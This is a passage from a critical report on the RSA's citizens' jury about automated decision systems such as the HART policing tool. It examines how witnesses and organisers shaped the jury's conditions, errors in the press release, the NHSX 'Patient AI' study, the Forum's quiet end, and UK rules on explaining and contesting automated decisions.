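The list does not fully answer the question. It sets no minimum level of accuracy, although jurors had argued about one for HART, and it does not name any use that would be wrong under all conditions, although some jurors objected to facial recognition on principle. Balaram and colleagues had promised a statement from the jury answering the question, but the RSA published its own account of the jurors' views, which attributed opinions to "some", "several" or "many" of them. In the ICO's juries, according to HeRC, a health research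 centre, members voted individually online after each scenario. Similar votes would have shown whether the whole jury supported the RSA's conditions or only a few confident speakers did.

### How much the organisers shaped the answer

In its 2019 report, the RSA compared its work with best practice for citizens' juries. The jury did well on length and pay, and its 29 members only slightly exceeded the usual maximum of 24. It was weaker on independence. The RSA said DeepMind stayed out of the delivery, but the RSA itself ran the jury, chose the witnesses, appointed the board that advised on them and wrote the report. The RSA also had an interest in the outcome, as it had already been arguing for citizens' juries.

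The RSA's standard is that witnesses should cover the main perspectives on an issue. Jurors heard 24 witnesses, but the report names only four, so readers cannot check the balance. On HART, the two named witnesses were the official who ran the tool and Oswald, an academic who had written about it with her. Oswald asked the jury hard questions about relevance, discrimination and the right to challenge a score, but the RSA mentions no witness who opposed using the tool. More generally, the research brief *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022) found no detailed, transparent account of how organisers choose experts or the people who oversee them.

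Witnesses can change what a jury concludes even when they try to be balanced. In *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022) described a one-day jury of 12 people that they held in 2019 on what makes data systems trustworthy. Kennedy gave a talk on five benefits and five risks, the last of which was that people defer to computers because computers seem objective. Jurors then added six criteria to their list, and four came directly from that risk, including a demand for constant human oversight. None of the six was in the jurors' top five at the end of the morning, but the final five they agreed in the afternoon included a "human fail-safe".

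The RSA's jurors reached the same condition after witnesses repeatedly told them that ADS were support tools and that a custody officer, not HART, took the decision. The witnesses probably strengthened a view that many jurors already held, since most people in the YouGov survey, who had heard no witnesses, were also uncomfortable with more fully automated decisions.

Kennedy and colleagues also cite the ICO's warning that witnesses at its own juries may have led jurors to undervalue explanations by stressing the accuracy of AI and not its limits. The RSA's jurors generally preferred accuracy to explainability in healthcare, where the main example was a tool they found impressive. The same caution applies to the workshops, since a facilitator with a background in monitoring the police may also influence a discussion.

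The RSA's summaries were another possible influence. Its staff wrote up the discussion after each session, and jurors could correct the text before agreeing to it at the start of the next. This was a real safeguard, but it could not cover the last session. The RSA did not say how jurors approved that session's summary, or whether they saw the final report before it came out a year later. It did suggest that future juries might keep their own records.

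In 2018 Balaram and colleagues wrote that they would survey the jurors "to evaluate the difference that an informed dialogue can make". The RSA had recruited the jurors by their attitudes to technology, so it needed only to ask about those attitudes again at the end. The 2019 report, Singh's post and the press release give no survey results, and there is no sign that the RSA published any elsewhere.

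The RSA wrote that the process "seemed to assuage" some of the more alarmist concerns. This is the organiser's impression and may be right, but deliberation does not always reassure people. Kennedy and colleagues asked their jurors to write down their feelings during the day. After the first discussion, before any expert had spoken, the jurors were more worried about data-driven systems than when they arrived, and none felt more positive.

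## How the results were published and how the Forum ended

### From the jury to the report

In 2018 Balaram and colleagues planned for the jury to reach its conclusions in June, with a final event in October and a report to close the programme. The jury kept to the June date. Involve wrote in a briefing paper before the October event that the jurors had met in May and June "to produce a set of conditions".

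The RSA had planned the October event for institutions to respond, but then changed its purpose. According to Involve, the day instead focused on one condition, explainability, with the Turing Institute and the ICO, and gave jurors a last chance to put recommendations to a wider group of stakeholders. This was probably a better use of the jurors' time, since the session on explanations produced their most specific requests, but it gave institutions less opportunity to answer them.

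The RSA's final report does not record a response from any institution. It came out in October 2019, a year after the event and eight months after the second workshop. The RSA also reused a diagram from 2018 without updating the statement that it "will be holding an event in autumn 2018" at which stakeholders would respond.

The delay, which the RSA did not explain, made the report less timely. In the meantime, the ICO and the Turing Institute had held their own juries and published an interim report, and San Francisco had banned its police from using facial recognition. One reader of Singh's launch post complained that "much of this kind of output has already been produced elsewhere".

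### The toolkit

Singh wrote that the team "did not start this process with the intention of creating a product". The toolkit emerged when the jurors' opinions turned out to form a set of conditions for designing and using ADS. The conditions take up one page. The rest of the report includes other material that an organisation could use, such as the prompts that facilitators gave the jury, 16 questions that jurors thought other citizens should ask about ADS, and a comparison of four ways to consult people.

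A council that wanted to buy a system for ranking housing applications could start by trying to answer the jurors' questions, which include "Who's profiting?" and how the data represents people without access to technology. It could then check the system against the conditions and, if doubts remained, hold its own public dialogue. The RSA advised organisers of such dialogues to work out whom the technology will affect, what participants need to learn, and how the results will change the system. It thought the last of these was potentially the most important, because an organisation that ignores the results may lose trust.

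The council would also have to choose a method. In a "future search", a large group of people with power over a subject, or knowledge of it, discuss its past and present and agree on a future they want. In an "appreciative enquiry", a smaller group starts from what already works and designs changes. The RSA recommended these two mainly for gaining insight and building trust. For governance questions, it preferred citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies, which are larger, often better known and more expensive. It acknowledged that organisers often frame a jury's question from the top down and may miss what matters most to the participants. Its own jurors, for example, kept returning to the loss of jobs.

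The toolkit is more useful for finding problems than for solving them. The RSA wrote that training data "must be unbiassed" but offered no test for bias, and it left the standards for audits to bodies in each sector. It also gave no example of an organisation that had used the toolkit. A council without AI expertise would know what to ask a supplier but might not be able to judge the answer.

### The press release

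The RSA ran one citizens' jury, according to the final report and the notes at the end of its press release. But the main text of the press release refers to "citizens' juries dealing with different contexts" and gives separate findings for criminal justice, healthcare and recruitment, which suggests there were three. The mistake matters because three separate groups asking for human oversight would be much stronger evidence than one group asking for it in three discussions.

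The plural "juries" probably came from the RSA's first announcement of the project, which promised "a series of citizens' juries" with "immersive scenarios to help participants understand the ethical issues". The press release repeats the second phrase almost word for word. Taylor also wrote of "juries" in the foreword to the final report. The trade publication Workplace Insight then repeated the passage, including the error, in *The future of public services will be built on engagement with AI*.

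The RSA also attributed some of the jury's opinions to "the public", and concluded that a programme of public engagement "could improve these numbers significantly". The numbers were YouGov's figures for awareness of ADS and opposition to them, and it is unclear which the RSA expected to improve. Engagement would almost certainly raise awareness, at least among the people who took part, but the RSA had very little evidence on whether it would reduce opposition. YouGov did its survey before the jury first met, and the RSA neither repeated it nor published results from its planned survey of the jurors. Its only evidence was its staff's impression that some fears had eased, and the fact that a minority of YouGov's respondents had chosen engagement as a way to increase support.

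Fewer than 30 people served as jurors, too few to change a national figure even if all of them had become supporters. A programme that could change it would need to reach people who never attend a jury, perhaps through news coverage or broadcasts, and the RSA had not tested such a programme. The final report does not contain this prediction, and its recommendation of "further experimentation" reflects the results more fairly.

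The press release also mentioned Ireland, where a citizens' assembly had helped lead to the referendum on legalising abortion. But the Irish parliament had set up that assembly and the government had promised to respond to its recommendations, while no institution had promised to respond to the RSA's jurors.

### Patient AI

The Forum had one follow-on project, a study with NHSX, the unit then responsible for technology in the NHS in England. Singh wrote in *Patient AI* (2019) that the jury had inspired the two organisations to look further into AI in the health system. In June and July 2019, before the jury's final report came out, RSA staff interviewed 12 people who developed, bought or used such systems. Each interview lasted about an hour and dealt mainly with how the NHS buys new technology and introduces it to staff.

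The participants were professionals who spoke to the RSA separately and had no common question to answer, so this was not a citizens' jury. The RSA nevertheless wrote in *Artificial intelligence in the NHS* that it had "deliberated with healthcare professionals and tech specialists". Singh also referred to "clinicians and patients in our sample", although the description of the method mentions no patients. Patients' views seem to have reached the RSA through the professionals. One senior clinician, for example, recalled a patient asking whether patients have a right to know when a radiologist overrules an AI system, and who is responsible if the system was right. The jurors had wanted a professional who could overrule the machine, but had not settled who would be responsible if the professional was wrong to do so.

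The title is a pun on the main recommendation, which was that the NHS should introduce AI patiently and with patients in mind. Interviewees preferred gradual changes that fit into clinical work to sudden ones. Several suggested starting with administrative tasks, where mistakes are less dangerous and staff can see whether the technology helps. Singh also found a persistent suspicion that the NHS was adopting technology for political or commercial reasons rather than to improve care.

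Interviewees also wanted better evidence, preferably from independent evaluations, that a new tool improves on what hospitals already have. They wanted continuing training for staff and proof that developers had dealt with bias. But suppliers said they needed staff time, money and data from the NHS to produce evidence, and couldn't get them without evidence. Some had offered to work with one London trust for free for six months or a year, or for about a dollar a scan, so that both sides could learn. Singh therefore recommended more small pilots.

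The last main finding was that new technology spreads more easily when a respected clinician supports it. One interviewee agreed that strong local leaders had produced the most successful projects, but warned that the NHS was bad at reproducing their success elsewhere. Singh therefore proposed a network of "clinical champions" rather than relying on a few enthusiasts.

These findings are sensible, though 12 interviews cannot show how common any of the opinions were. The RSA had said in a footnote to the 2019 report that its coming work with the NHS would focus on how to meet the citizens' conditions when bringing AI into healthcare. *Patient AI* discusses some of the same issues, such as bias and training, but Singh did not go through the conditions or assess whether the NHS was meeting them.

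The RSA also made too much of the jury when it presented the study. Its blog post said the first project had shown public support for new technology in healthcare under certain conditions, and concluded that "there is a mandate for innovation." But the jurors were not a representative sample, and the RSA's own survey had found far more opposition than support in healthcare. NHSX, which was about to set up a £250 million AI laboratory, had an interest in hearing about a mandate. According to Digital Health's *‘Human-centred’ innovation needed to successful adopt AI in the NHS* (2019), NHSX had also commissioned the study, though the RSA called it a collaboration.

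### The end of the Forum

In the 2019 report, the RSA promised to "continue to convene the Forum for Ethical AI", to try other ways of engaging citizens, and to look more deeply at the institutions in its case studies. Singh hoped the Forum would play "a key role" in public conversations about AI. The RSA partly kept its promise about institutions with the NHSX study, which appears to be the last work it published under the Forum's name.

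The RSA's project page, *Forum for ethical AI*, is now in the organisation's archive. It describes the citizens' jury as "the first phase of this work" but mentions no second phase, not even the NHSX study, and lists DeepMind as the only partner. The page has no closing statement and gives no end date for the project. The RSA seems to have let the Forum lapse without announcing it, and no reason is on record.

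DeepMind's account of the project is also missing. The RSA wrote in its 2019 report that DeepMind had published a blog post about its involvement, but gave only the general address of the company's blog. No such post has been found. The post might have answered some questions about DeepMind's role, such as whether the company helped to set the jury's question.

The two organisations worked together again in May 2023, when they held a roundtable on how AI might personalise education throughout people's lives. Tombazzi and Lai (2023) described it in *The shifting landscape of learning and AI*, the first of three articles. DeepMind had become Google DeepMind a month earlier, when Google merged it with another of its AI teams. The policymakers, practitioners and learners who took part also discussed where education should avoid AI, but the RSA's overview of the series, *AI and the future of learning*,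 is openly enthusiastic about the technology. Neither the overview nor the first article mentions the Forum or DeepMind Ethics & Society, the unit that had funded it.

### Who used the results

Outside the RSA, Involve made the clearest use of the Forum's work. Its March 2019 report took up the three issues that Balaram and colleagues had chosen for deliberation, and Involve's roundtables had discussed the Forum. This influence is documented, but it was within a small circle, since Involve had links with DeepMind and Burall. An online catalogue of AI ethics tools also listed the RSA's toolkit on 25 October 2019, describing it largely in the RSA's own words, but the listing does not show that anyone used the toolkit.

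The Forum's influence on the ICO and the Turing Institute is harder to judge. The two bodies published guidance called *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020, after the RSA's session on explanations and after holding their own juries. But Balaram and colleagues had reported in 2018 that the government had already commissioned them to produce a framework for explaining automated decisions, so the guidance would very likely have existed without the Forum. The RSA's jurors may have influenced how the ICO designed its juries or what it asked them, but neither the RSA nor Involve claimed this.

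Balaram later became head of AI research and ethics at the NHS AI Lab, which NHSX set up. In 2022 the Lab announced a trial of an algorithmic impact assessment that the Ada Lovelace Institute had designed for projects seeking access to NHS medical images. Balaram may well have brought an interest in such assessments to the NHS from the 2018 report, but the AI Now Institute's original proposal was widely known by then, so the trial is weak evidence of the Forum's influence.

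### Explanation and appeal in UK law

The jurors had asked for a legal requirement to explain particular decisions and a right to appeal against them. When they met, the General Data Protection Regulation generally prevented organisations from making significant decisions about people by wholly automated means, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorised.

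The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule in the UK. Organisations may now make such decisions on most legal grounds, but tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The police have similar rules with further exemptions.

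The jurors would probably welcome the right to contest a decision. They might be less happy that the Act makes it easier for an organisation to do without a trained person until somebody objects, since they wanted one to make the decision in the first place. The information given about a decision may also be less detailed than they wanted for people assessed by HART.

These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. They should apply when an official approves whatever the computer recommends. One of the RSA's jurors had seen this danger in systems meant only to inform: "It's not informing; it's making decisions for you. People are lazy." But the safeguards do not apply if a custody officer seriously considers a risk score before deciding, so the Act does not resolve the conflict between the jurors' wish for a human decision-maker and their wish for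 a right to an explanation.
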